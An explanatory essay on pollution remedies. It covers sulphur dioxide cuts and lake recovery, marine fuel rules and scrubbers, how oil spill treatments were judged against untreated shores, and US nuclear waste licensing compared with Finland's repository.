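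The United States left the choice of method to the power companies. In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which eventually capped power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Each plant had to hold one allowance for every ton it emitted, and it could buy or sell allowances. If one plant could remove a ton for $200 and another for $600, both could gain by having the first remove more and sell its spare allowances to the second. Many plants switched to low-sulphur coal.

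Emissions fell far below the limit. EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) gives 936,000 tons for plants in the programme in 2021, 94% less than in 1990. Trading was only one cause of the drop, along with stricter later rules and cheap natural gas, which displaced a lot of coal.

The improvement can also partly reverse. E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* reports that sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by more than 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000 tons, as the Trump administration promoted coal. The 2025 total is still a small fraction of the 1990 level.

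In Sudbury, the Superstack alone emitted nearly 1.2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1973. Governments limited Inco to 265,000 tonnes a year from 1994 and later told it to reach 66,000 by 2015. According to CIM Magazine's *A legacy project in progress*, a further 85% cut made the Superstack obsolete, since so little sulphur was left to disperse, and the smelter's owner planned to replace it in 2020 with two 140-metre chimneys.

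### How far the lakes recovered

Emissions from Sudbury's smelters had acidified more than 7,000 lakes badly enough to harm the life in them. *Limnology in northeastern Ontario* (Keller, 2009) reports that after the smelters cut their sulphur and metal emissions by about 90% from the 1960s peak, sulphate in the lakes fell and pH rose. In some formerly acid lakes, pH rose above 6, the level below which many sensitive species suffer. Plankton, insects and fish began to return.

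Many of the lakes were still acidic, though, and some of the damage had outlasted its cause. Decades of acid had washed calcium out of the surrounding soils, and only the slow weathering of rock replaces it. *Daphnia*, a small crustacean that many fish eat, needs a lot of calcium. Copper and nickel remained high in lakes within about 30 kilometres of Sudbury.

Sulphur stored in the ground could also make a recovering lake acidic again. Swan Lake had been recovering until a drought in 1986 and 1987 dried out the soils around it. When the rain returned, it washed stored sulphur and metals into the water. The pH fell from about 5.7 to 4.5, making the lake roughly sixteen times more acidic, although no more acid was falling on it than before.

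Recovery has been slow elsewhere too. Czech sulphur emissions have fallen more than 90% from their 1980s peak, but the two mountain lakes studied in *Aquatic quillworts, Isoëtes echinospora and I. lacustris under acidic stress* still have no fish. *Long-term trends in water chemistry of acid-sensitive Swedish lakes show slow recovery* finds that most Swedish lakes have not returned to their reference conditions, though their chemistry is improving.

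Scandinavian governments spread lime on thousands of lakes to neutralise the acid without waiting for emissions to fall. This is masking, because a lake turns acid again if the liming stops while acid rain continues. But liming can keep a fish population alive in the meantime, which matters where a lost population might never return. Ontario had an estimated 19,000 acidified lakes, many hard to reach, and the Canadian and American governments gave priority to cutting emissions. Both approaches made sense, given how slowly the lakes have recovered.

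### The 2020 limit on marine fuel

Ships kept burning some of the dirtiest fuel in the world long after power stations had begun to clean up. Many used the thick residue from oil refining, which could legally contain up to 3.5% sulphur. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit to 0.5%. Some coastal areas, including the Baltic and North Seas, already had a limit of 0.1%.

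The rule worked quickly. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, cite a fall of about 80%, or some 9 million tonnes a year, in sulphur dioxide from shipping. Particles from ship exhaust also alter storm clouds, and the busy shipping lanes near Singapore used to have noticeably more lightning than the sea on either side. *Lightning declines over shipping lanes following regulation of fuel sulfur emissions* (2024) found that this excess dropped almost at once in 2020.

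The same study reports that high-sulphur fuel fell from essentially all the fuel sold at the port of Singapore to less than 35%. It is still sold because the IMO lets ships burn it if they have an approved scrubber. High-sulphur fuel is cheaper, so a large ship can recover the cost of a scrubber within a few years.

Most ship scrubbers are open-loop. They spray seawater through the exhaust, where it absorbs the sulphur dioxide and its natural alkalinity neutralises some of the acid. The ship then discharges the water into the sea. IVL's *Government bans scrubber discharge in Swedish waters* (2025) reports that emissions to air have decreased but emissions to water have increased. A closed-loop scrubber recirculates treated water and discharges much less of it, but the discharge is more concentrated.

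The sulphur is probably the smaller problem, since seawater already contains a lot of sulphate. But the spray also washes metals and oily compounds out of the exhaust. Maritime Professional's *Denmark Bans Discharge of Scrubber Water* (2024) reports that, according to the Danish environment ministry, scrubber water contributes to excessive levels of lead, cadmium and several tar substances in the sea.

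Laboratory tests suggest that scrubber washwater is quite toxic. In 2021 Peter Thor and colleagues exposed copepods, tiny crustaceans at the base of the marine food web, to washwater from three ships in the North Sea. More copepods died, and the young moulted less successfully, in seawater containing 1% washwater from an open-loop scrubber. For the two closed-loop scrubbers, 0.1% or less was enough. These were the lowest concentrations tested, so the threshold for harm may be lower.

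Supporters of scrubbers reply that a ship's wake dilutes the discharge within minutes. The argument is reasonable for one ship in the open ocean, but Inco made the same argument for its chimney. It is much weaker for metals that build up in the mud of a busy port or in the Baltic, a shallow sea that takes decades to exchange its water.

Sweden, Denmark and Finland have banned the discharges throughout their territorial waters. The Swedish and Danish bans on open-loop discharge began on 1 July 2025, and both will extend to closed-loop scrubbers in 2029. DNV's *Ban on discharge of water from open loop EGCSS in coastal waters* describes an agreement among the countries of the OSPAR Convention, which covers the north-east Atlantic. They will ban open-loop discharge in ports and inland waters from July 2027 and all scrubber discharge there from July 2029, although any country can delay by three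 years. Ships can still discharge farther out, so these bans protect the coast but don't end the pollution. Burning low-sulphur fuel avoids the discharge altogether.

### The warming that sulphate had hidden

Sulphate particles cool the planet by scattering sunlight back to space. Water also condenses on them to form clouds with more and smaller droplets, which reflect more light. Samset and colleagues cite an estimate that particle pollution of all kinds was cooling the Earth's surface by 0.4°C in 2019. This cooling was unintended, and it masked part of the warming from greenhouse gases. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet deliberately by injecting sulphate into the stratosphere.

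Sulphate lasts for days in the lower atmosphere, while much of the carbon dioxide from the same chimney stays in the air for centuries. When a country cleans up its sulphur pollution, the cooling from sulphate therefore fades quickly, while the warming from carbon dioxide remains.

China has carried out the largest recent clean-up. East Asia has cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by about 75% since the early 2010s, or 20 million tonnes a year, more than twice the cut from shipping. To estimate the effect on temperature, Samset and colleagues ran each of eight climate models ten times with strong pollution controls in East Asia and ten times with weak ones. The clean-up warmed the world by 0.07°C on average, with a spread between models of 0.05°C either way. The most sensitive model gave 0.15°C of warming, and another gave a slight cooling. The models differ mainly in how particles affect clouds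 over the North Pacific.

The result would explain much of the recent acceleration in global warming. The world warmed by 0.18°C per decade between 1980 and 2009, and by about 0.25°C per decade from 2010 to 2023 after filtering out natural year-to-year swings. The East Asian clean-up adds about 0.05°C per decade, which brings the expected rate to 0.23°C. The study treats this as an upper limit because it assumes the full effect has already appeared. Methane is a weaker explanation because its contribution since 2010 has been close to its average over the previous thirty years.

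Estimates for shipping vary more. Scientists usually express them as extra heating in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. On that scale, the carbon dioxide people have added since the industrial revolution accounts for a little over 2. Samset and colleagues cite a range of 0.05–0.10 for the 2020 fuel rule. In 2024 a NASA-led team under Tianle Yuan estimated 0.2 over the oceans, or about 0.14 over the whole globe. In 2025 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues put the figure at 0.5.

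Hansen's figure is probably too high. It relies on satellite measurements showing that the North Pacific and North Atlantic have become darker, which could have causes besides cleaner ship fuel. Samset and colleagues found that East Asia's clean-up also darkens the North Pacific, and natural changes in ocean temperature affect the clouds there too. Most modelling studies imply that the fuel rule will warm the world by less than a tenth of a degree. Researchers still dispute whether anyone could detect this warming against natural variation in the first few years.

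The health benefits are much larger. In 2018, before the fuel rule took effect, Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues estimated that it would cut early deaths from ship pollution by about a third, saving well over 100,000 lives a year. Researchers led by Qiang Zhang at Tsinghua University estimated that fine-particle pollution killed about 400,000 fewer people in China in 2017 than in 2013. Sulphate was only part of that pollution, and both estimates depend on models of how exposure affects mortality. Even so, keeping the air dirty to avoid several hundredths of a degree of warming would have done far more harm than good.

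It would not have prevented the warming for good, either. A tall chimney moves sulphur downwind, where it harms people and lakes as it lands. The people there can measure the damage and demand a remedy, as Canadians did. When sulphur masks warming, the damage builds up unseen. Each year of burning coal adds more carbon dioxide to the air, while the cooling from sulphate grows only if people emit more sulphur every year. Removing the sulphur ends the harm it does downwind but exposes the warming, which only cuts in greenhouse gases can address at the source.

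East Asia has less than 10 million tonnes a year of sulphur dioxide left to cut, so further cuts there will probably expose less warming than the last clean-up did. India has yet to do most of its clean-up. In July 2025 its government exempted most coal plants from a rule that would have required scrubbers.

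## Cleaning up oil spills

Scrubbers and low-sulphur fuel stop pollution before it escapes, but after an oil spill, responders have to treat oil that is already among the animals they want to save. Waves, sunlight and bacteria also remove oil on their own, so a clean-up is worth doing only if it leaves the shore or sea in better condition than leaving the oil untreated would have. Responders can rarely tell whether it did unless they leave some oil untreated for comparison.

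### Detergent on Cornish shores

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon hit a reef off Cornwall, in south-west England, with 117,000 tons of crude oil on board. According to *From the Torrey Canyon to Today* (Hawkins, Evans and colleagues, 2017), about 14,000 tons came ashore in Cornwall, and clean-up crews put some 10,000 tons of detergent on it. The detergents were an early kind of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into droplets. They were industrial cleaning agents made mostly of toxic solvent. Where a beach was hard to reach, crews rolled full drums over the cliff to burst on the rocks.

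The priority was to save the beaches for tourism. Meanwhile, the Marine Biological Association's laboratory in Plymouth sent scientists to see what was happening to the wildlife. They had studied some of these shores for years, so they knew what normally lived there. *Shore Surveys*, a chapter of the laboratory's book *Torrey Canyon Pollution and Marine Life* (Smith, 1968), compares shores that had oil alone, oil and detergent, detergent that had drifted in from elsewhere, or neither.

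Oil alone did little harm to life on the rocks. At Godrevy, where crews had used no detergent, more than 90% of the barnacles under the oil had cleared an opening through it. Limpets grazed on the oil and passed it through their guts with no apparent ill effect. On shores heavily sprayed with detergent, limpets, crabs and fish died in large numbers, and the damage extended well beyond the oiled areas.

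The clearest comparison was near Porthtowan, where an unsprayed shore owned by the National Trust, a conservation charity, lay next to one that crews had sprayed with detergent. That summer the unsprayed rocks had their normal animals and plants, while the sprayed rocks were unusually green because the limpets that normally graze on algae were gone. Neighbouring rocks get much the same waves and weather, so the detergent is the only likely cause of the difference.

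Godrevy recovered in two to three years, while heavily sprayed Porthleven took about 13 to 15. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the delay to the loss of limpets. Without them, green algae covered the rocks, followed by dense brown seaweed that sheltered huge numbers of young limpets. These limpets stripped the shore bare and then starved, which let the seaweed return. Some observers mistook the thick seaweed for recovery, but these swings continued for years.

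Clean-up crews used detergent so widely that biologists had hardly any shore they could be sure was untreated to compare with the rest. *Torrey Canyon Pollution and Marine Life* recommends that in future they "be left in possession of a control", meaning an untreated shore. The book accepts that holiday beaches came first and allows for careful use of detergent on them. But it also describes a more restrained clean-up on Guernsey, where detergent had to be paid for at six shillings a gallon. People there used it mainly on slipways and sea walls and pumped up about 3,000 tons of oil instead. Rock pools on the worst-polluted reefs kept their normal animals.

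### Hot-water washing in Alaska

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons (about 42 million litres) of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Tides kept moving oil from one beach to another, so there was good reason to treat the shoreline. According to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Shoreline Treatment Techniques* (1993), Exxon's crews found that cold water made the oil thick and hard to move, so they switched to high-pressure hoses and water at 60–70°C. This loosened the oil and drove it down the beach, where floating barriers held it for skimmers to collect. Crews probably washed as much as 150 miles (240 kilometres) of shore this way in 1989.

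Officials knew that hot water could kill shore life. That May the state's main contractor wrote that Admiral Yost, the head of the Coast Guard, seemed to prefer a "clean, dead beach" to a live one with some oil on it. State officials also thought the damage was acceptable because the oil threatened salmon streams, bird-nesting areas and places where seals come ashore.

Some of the work done because people were watching is harder to defend. Exxon had workers wipe rocks by hand in front of television cameras, which supervisors on all sides thought was useless. It also reported its progress in miles treated, whether or not the washing helped. Because the worst beaches would have slowed that progress, Exxon later often sent crews to moderately oiled beaches that they could finish quickly.

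This time, though, responders deliberately left some oiled shores untreated. *Trends in Natural Removal of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1991) describes 18 oiled monitoring stations, four of them on shores that Exxon left alone in the summer of 1989. *Thirty-seven Years of Repeated Photography following the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Mearns, Shigenaka and Chu, 2026) describes a longer biological programme at 21 sites, some with no oil, some with oil that nobody cleaned, and some with oil that crews washed off. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the oil, and comparing the last two shows the effect of washing.

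NOAA, which ran the programme, found that washed sites at first lost more of their plants and animals than unwashed oiled sites. DeVogelaere and Foster (1994), in *Damage and Recovery in Intertidal Fucus gardneri Assemblages*, measured rockweed, a seaweed that shelters many other species, near the top of its range on the shore. After 18 months, it covered 80% of the rock at unoiled sites and under 1% at oiled and cleaned ones. All their oiled sites had some cleaning, so these figures combine the harm from oil with the harm from treatment.

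In April 1991 NOAA announced that hot-water washing had done more harm than good. The washing had also carried oil down to the lower shore, where more sensitive animals live. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation replied that NOAA had closely monitored only one treatment and otherwise relied on poor records of where crews had sprayed, and that one year of data was too little to predict recovery. These were fair criticisms of the forecast, but the department accepted that the method was extremely harsh.

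### The dispute over recovery

Four large studies of the Exxon Valdez shores reached different conclusions about how much harm the spill had done. *Sampling design begets conclusions* (Peterson, McDonald and colleagues, 2001) attributes this largely to statistical power, a study's chance of detecting a real effect. Life on a rocky shore is so patchy that a survey with few samples can miss even a large loss of mussels.

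Peterson and colleagues compared 15 design decisions in a study paid for by Exxon and one paid for by the spill's government trustees. In 12 of them, Exxon's study made the choice that was less likely to detect damage. On sheltered rocky shores it detected a loss of rockweed and sometimes of limpets, whereas the trustees' study and NOAA's also found large losses of mussels and barnacles. The comparison was not neutral, because one of the colleagues, McDonald, had worked on the trustees' study. *Comparison of two shoreline assessment programs* notes that the trustees' study depended on finding well-matched pairs of sites and concentrated on moderately to heavily oiled shores. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the average oiled beach, but these limitations don't account for the losses it found on the worst ones.

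The length of recovery is also disputed. On washed rocky shores, average rockweed cover fell from about 80% in 1989 to below 5% in 1990, then climbed above 60% by 1993. Gary Shigenaka, a NOAA biologist, later concluded that shore populations had largely recovered by that year. But the new plants were all about the same age, many died together, and cover dropped to about 20% in 1995.

Hawkins and colleagues list recovery times of more than nine years for treated shores in Alaska and three years for untreated ones. For the 1978 Amoco Cadiz spill in Brittany, they list seven to eight years for treated shores and about three for untreated ones. The difference may be partly because crews treated the shores with the most oil.

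Decades of photographs make any single recovery date look doubtful. Mearns and colleagues describe an oiled boulder that was never cleaned, where rockweed cover has ranged from under 5% to over 90%, with seven peaks by 2025. Rockweed also rises and falls at sites the oil never reached. Without those sites for comparison, someone could easily mistake an ordinary bad year for lasting damage, or a good year for recovery.

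Shigenaka, Weaver and colleagues (2025) later tested the effects of washing without oil by comparing washed and unwashed plots on clean beaches (*Long-term physical and biological recovery of disturbed intertidal beach habitat*). The mix of sand and gravel took seven to nine years to recover, but the animals living in it took one to three. This is evidence against the idea that the animals could not return until the fine sediment did. However, animals can recolonise a plot from the undisturbed beach around it more easily than they can recolonise a whole washed shoreline.

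Clams returned slowly to the treated beaches. *Status of intertidal infaunal communities following the Exxon Valdez oil spill* reports that littleneck clams did not match their numbers at unoiled sites until 2000, and links the delay to the loss of fine sediment. But biologists who sampled beaches in 2002 predicted that full recovery would take several more decades. The evidence is strong that washing added to the initial damage, but mixed on whether it delayed recovery by many years.

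### Dispersants in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil then flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Responders sprayed about 1.07 million gallons (4 million litres) of dispersant on the surface. They injected another 771,000 gallons (2.9 million litres) at the wellhead, about 1,500 metres down, where nobody had used dispersant on a large scale before.

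Modern dispersants are much less toxic than the Cornish detergents. Their active ingredients are surfactants, molecules with one end that attaches to oil and another that attaches to water. Surfactants lower the tension between the two liquids, so waves or turbulence can break the oil into droplets small enough to stay suspended. Halving the diameter of the droplets doubles the total surface area bacteria can feed on. Dispersants move oil from the sea surface into the water below without destroying it, which reduces the threat to birds, turtles and the coast but increases the threat to fish larvae and corals.

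The evidence for injecting dispersant at the wellhead comes mainly from models. In 2017 Jonas Gros and colleagues simulated one day of the spill and estimated that injection cut the vapours reaching the air by 28% and benzene, which causes cancer, about 2,000-fold. That would have mattered a great deal to the crews working above the well. In 2018 Claire Paris and colleagues argued from BP's own data that the injection had done little, because the force of the blowout was already breaking the oil into tiny droplets. There was no identical, untreated well to compare against.

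There is also some evidence that dispersants do harm. In laboratory tests on deep Gulf water, Sara Kleindienst and colleagues found in 2015 that dispersant suppressed some of the bacteria that eat oil, although in other experiments oil broke down faster with dispersant. In a health study of more than 30,000 people involved in the response, workers who had probably been exposed to dispersants were more likely to report coughing, wheezing and burning eyes. The workers reported their own jobs and symptoms, which makes the link less certain.

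The US National Academies' review, *The Use of Dispersants in Marine Oil Spill Response* (2020), concluded that dispersants can be a useful tool. They can reduce the danger to responders and to wildlife at the surface, but they expose more life below it to oil. At low and moderate concentrations, dispersed oil seemed no more toxic than the same amount of oil mixed into the water by physical force alone. The committee recommended weighing the options for each spill, which is sensible because the best choice depends on which species live in the affected area and where.

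The sand barriers built off Louisiana under political pressure were a clearer failure. The state's governor, Bobby Jindal, demanded long barriers to block the oil, and federal officials approved some of them despite doubts among their experts. A presidential commission found that the barriers cost about $220 million and trapped little more than 1,000 barrels of the millions that escaped.

### When treatment is better than waiting

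Hawkins and colleagues advise leaving most wave-beaten rocky shores alone, despite pressure to be seen "doing something". This advice does not apply to every habitat. Most limpets survived the oil from the Torrey Canyon, but it killed several thousand seabirds, and waiting three years for a shore to become clean does not help birds.

Waves do much less to clean a salt marsh. *Heavily Oiled Salt Marsh following the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2015) compared treatments on heavily oiled test plots over two years. Plots left alone barely improved. Removing oil and dead plants by hand started the recovery, but using heavy machinery also mixed oil into the soil and increased erosion. Here the untreated plots supported the case for a clean-up, and comparing the treatments showed which method to use.

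Oil can also last much longer than it appears to. According to *Long-term persistence of oil from the Exxon Valdez spill in two-layer beaches*, responders in Alaska stopped work in 1992 because they assumed the remaining oil would disappear within a few years, but it persisted beneath the surface of gravel beaches. USGS's *Wildlife recovery following Exxon Valdez oil spill was highly variable* reports that sea otters were exposed to this oil long after the shores looked clean, and that it affected their survival until at least the mid-2000s. Washing the surface and waiting for the rest to disappear did not prevent some of the most lasting harm.

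In *Lessons Learned From the Exxon Valdez Spill*, NOAA says it would not rule out hot-water washing but hopes to use it more wisely. It also recommends that planners discuss leaving some sites untreated before a spill happens.

### Comparing the options before acting

To choose a treatment, responders now commonly use net environmental benefit analysis, or a newer version called spill impact mitigation assessment. They predict where the oil will go and what it will harm if nobody intervenes. They then estimate how each available treatment would change that harm, weigh the gains against the losses, and choose a treatment or a combination only if it would improve on doing nothing.

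One version uses simple scores. Suppose the expected harm without treatment, on a scale from 1 to 4, is 4 for seabirds, 4 for a marsh and 2 for fish larvae. Planners rate how much dispersant would help or hurt each, from –4 to +4, and choose +3, +3 and –2. Multiplying each harm by its rating and adding the results gives 12 + 12 – 4 = 20. Skimming oil off the surface helps the birds and the marsh a little and doesn't affect the larvae, so it might score 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. But if the slick is over a major spawning ground, the larvae might have a harm of 4 and a dispersant rating of –4. Dispersant would then score 12 + 12 – 16 = 8, the same as skimming.

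The scores are judgments, and people who fish for a living may weigh larvae and seabirds differently than a hotel owner would. The method at least requires them to argue about this openly, preferably before a spill, when the media aren't yet watching.

An early version helped decide what to do about the buried oil in Alaska. *Excavation and rock washing treatment technology* (1990) assessed a proposal to dig up beaches and wash the rocks in a machine. NOAA chaired the committee, which also included the state and Exxon. According to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation, the analysis recommended against the proposal, and this became federal policy. Digging may well have done more damage than the oil did, even counting the harm to otters. But the oil did not disappear as soon as expected, and any comparison with doing nothing depends on an accurate forecast of how long the oil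 will last.

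## Nuclear plants licensed before there was a place for their waste

Since the 1970s, American regulators have licensed nuclear reactors in the expectation that the government would later open a permanent repository for the waste, which it still has not done. Unlike the responders in Alaska, who stopped work in 1992 because they expected nature to remove the remaining oil, the regulators have relied on a remedy that people would have to build. Their licensing of reactors is the closest industrial precedent for approving an activity because a repair is expected later.

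The waste is spent fuel, bundles of rods filled with uranium that can no longer sustain an efficient chain reaction. Fresh from the reactor, it can give someone standing nearby a fatal dose of radiation within minutes, and it stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Operators cool it in a deep pool of water for at least five years. They can then move it to dry casks, large steel and concrete containers that cool it without pumps. Most specialists agree it should end up in a repository, a network of tunnels deep in stable rock.

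### The court's question in 1979

Early American plants had small pools because their designers expected to ship the fuel away within a few years, mostly to reprocessing factories that would extract the usable uranium and plutonium. In 1977 President Carter suspended reprocessing because plutonium can also be used in bombs, and the pools began to fill up. The Vermont Yankee plant would have had to close in August 1978, so its owner asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to move the racks closer together and fit 2,000 fuel assemblies into a pool meant for 600. The owner of the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota asked to increase its pool's capacity from 198 assemblies to 687.

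Opponents argued that the fuel might never leave, and that the NRC should study that possibility before allowing more fuel to be stored. An NRC appeal board replied that the commission had already settled the matter. In 1977 the NRC had said it "would not continue to license reactors if it did not have reasonable confidence" in safe disposal. But it said this while refusing to hold an inquiry into disposal, and one of its commissioners, Peter Bradford, objected that no hearing had ever tested that claim.

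The case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulators. Its decision in *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979) let both plants keep their larger pools. But the judges sent the case back to the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that there would be somewhere else to put the fuel by 2007–09, when the plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. They accepted that any answer "can never rise above a prediction".

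### The expected date

The NRC answered in 1984 with five "waste confidence" findings. The second was that at least one repository would be available by 2007–09. The court had asked about those years, but they also left about ten years to spare, because Congress had passed a law in 1982 with the goal of opening a repository by 1998. The NRC treated that law as evidence of a strong national commitment, while public interest groups thought it too ambiguous to support any date. The commission admitted that its decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years.

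In 1987 Congress told the Energy Department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in the Nevada desert. Three years later the NRC (1990) moved the expected date for a repository to the first quarter of the twenty-first century. It explained that naming a specific year "would misleadingly imply a degree of precision now unattainable". It also decided to review its findings every ten years instead of every five, unless something important happened sooner. The NRC was honest about the uncertainty in the date, but it was wrong to schedule reviews less often, since a forecast that has just slipped needs checking more often.

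The commission also argued that a repository required no major technical breakthrough, and that finding Yucca Mountain unsuitable would cause delay but not reduce confidence in the method. Both points were reasonable, but together they meant that a failure at Yucca Mountain, the only site under study, would hardly count against the finding that disposal was feasible.

The Energy Department applied to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in 2008, and the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010. That December the NRC (2010), which had earlier proposed a target of 50–60 years after a reactor's licence ended, dropped the date altogether and found reasonable assurance that a repository would be available "when necessary". It said it could not predict when the country would overcome the political and social obstacles, but that building a repository would take 25–35 years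 after that. One purpose of the update was to keep the waste question from slowing applications for new reactors.

| Decision | Expected repository | How long fuel could safely stay in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–09 | At least 30 years after the operating licence expires |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years after the licence, including any renewal |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years after the licence, including any renewal |

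The first two forecasts were wrong. The third is almost impossible to disprove in advance, because the NRC defined "when necessary" as before storage became unsafe. If a reactor runs for 60 years, its fuel could stay in storage until 120 years after the plant opened.

### What the NRC had not analysed

Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community, whose land is next to one of the plants in the 1979 case, successfully challenged the 2010 decision. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit expressed "considerable skepticism" that the country could agree on a site, but ruled on simpler grounds.

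American environmental law requires an agency to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The agency can skip the second step only if the chance of harm is "remote and speculative", which in practice means close to zero. A "reasonable assurance" that a repository will open falls well short of showing that the chance of never having one is that low. The NRC therefore had to work out what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, but it had not done so. It had assumed there would be one even in its standard table of the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. The commission called the exercise abstract, and the court replied that the commission "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic ...".

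The NRC had made a similar mistake about fires, which can start if a pool loses its water and exposes the fuel to air. It had estimated the probability of a fire but not the consequences. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a fire is one in a million each year, the expected loss is $10 a year for a fire that does $10 million of damage and $500,000 a year for one that does $500 billion. The court accepted that the NRC might still find the risk insignificant once it had considered both probability and consequences.

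Several pools had also leaked into groundwater. The NRC argued that past leaks had done negligible near-term harm to health and that its inspectors would keep watch. The judges answered that the leaks might have been harmless because of local conditions "or even sheer luck", and that they showed little about another thirty years of storage. They also refused to accept the inspection programme as scientific evidence that future leaks would be harmless.

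The ruling required a better analysis, but it did not require a repository or forbid the NRC to license reactors. The commission itself stopped issuing final licences that depended on the decision.

### The 2014 rule and later rulings

Two years later the NRC adopted a new rule, *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), and resumed licensing. The new environmental study covered storage for 60 years after a reactor's licence ended, for another 100 years, and indefinitely in case a repository never opened. Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Replace Waste Confidence Decision, Ends Licensing Suspension* reports that the NRC concluded dry casks could hold the fuel safely in all three cases. The NRC also stopped using the name "waste confidence", citing near-unanimous public comment.

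This conclusion assumes that people will guard the casks for as long as the fuel remains and replace them about once a century. Like liming an acid lake, such storage works only as long as people keep it up. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC at the time, questioned the assumption and asked why anyone would need a repository if indefinite storage on the surface did so little harm.

States and environmental groups sued again and lost. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), Judge David Sentelle of the D.C. Circuit, who had also written the 2012 opinion, held that the NRC did not have to consider halting licensing because the rule was not itself a licence. The challengers pointed out that the study did not cover the worst cases. Its earthquake data applied to about 70% of reactor sites, and the NRC conceded that an accident could do more harm where more people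 lived nearby. The court agreed that the estimates were not a strict upper limit, but it found the study thorough enough and deferred to the NRC's technical predictions.

Under the two rulings, a regulator has to analyse what happens if the promised remedy never arrives, but it has a lot of freedom to choose optimistic assumptions. Courts may now demand even less. In May 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference under the same environmental law. Three weeks later it restored a licence for a private spent-fuel store in Texas. It ruled that the opponents had no right to sue because they had not been parties to the NRC's proceedings, and it left open whether the NRC can license such stores at all.

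### The fuel in 2026

The United States has more than 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel, according to Patteson's *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (2026). Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) reports that the fuel is stored at nearly 75 sites and projects that the total will reach about 180,000 tons by the time today's reactors retire. The law caps Yucca Mountain at 70,000 tons, so it could not take even the present amount.

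Patteson reports that the Yucca Mountain site is unfinished and abandoned (*Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, 2026). The Trump administration wants to store waste in states that volunteer, according to Northey and Camacho (*Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*, 2026). In July 2026 the Energy Department advanced five states in its search for hosts. A week later Nevada's senators announced a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. Portuondo describes the bill as in line with the White House plan (*Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, 2026).

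Taxpayers are already paying for the delay. The Energy Department signed contracts with the power companies to start collecting their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It collected none, and the companies sued for the cost of storing the fuel. By late 2024 the government had paid them more than $11 billion, and the department expected to owe tens of billions more. The money comes from a standing federal fund for court judgments. The department and Congress could end the delay, but they bear little of its cost, because the payments don't reduce the department's own budget and Congress doesn't have to vote on them.

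### Whether licensing was a mistake

Licensing plants without a repository may still have been the right decision. The NRC says dry casks have released no radiation that harmed the public since American plants began using them in 1986. Nuclear plants also replaced coal. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. If American regulators had waited for a repository, the extra coal smoke would almost certainly have killed far more people than the stored fuel has.

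The delay did little harm, mainly because spent fuel is solid and compact and stays where operators put it. A government that is thirty years late with a repository still has nearly all the waste in containers, whereas CFCs and sulphur dioxide disperse into the air once released.

Storing spent fuel in pools is riskier than storing it in casks. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the water in the pool at Unit 4 fell several metres. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found that water leaking in from the space above the reactor had helped keep the fuel covered. Nobody had planned this, which supports what the judges said about sheer luck.

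Defenders of the NRC also argue that the obstacles were political, and the evidence mostly supports them. Nevada formally objected to Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overrode it. In 2015 NRC staff finished their safety review and found that the design met the requirements except those on land and water rights. However, opponents had raised 318 objections to the application, and the licensing boards had agreed to hear all but 17. No board ever ruled on them, so nobody knows whether the repository would have been licensed.

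A political obstacle can stop a remedy as completely as a technical one. The NRC correctly considered politics outside its control, but its forecast still depended on politics.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland also opened its reactors before it had a place for their waste. In 1983 its government set a timetable to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal around 2020. At first one of its two plants could send spent fuel to the Soviet Union, and later to Russia, but in 1994 parliament passed a law to end these exports, which removed the easy alternative to disposal in Finland. In 2000 the municipality of Eurajoki, which could have vetoed the repository, agreed to host it.

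On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government gave the waste company Posiva the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository. Construction had begun 22 years earlier, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400–450 metres underground. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

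Posiva has not yet buried any spent fuel. The regulator must first carry out a final inspection, and Posiva has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The safety review ran about two and a half years past its original deadline. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, only as much as American reactors produce in about three years, and Posiva expects to keep burying it until the 2120s. Posiva must also submit an updated long-term safety justification within ten years. Finland is at least six years late on a forecast it made 43 years ago, which is still much better than the American record.

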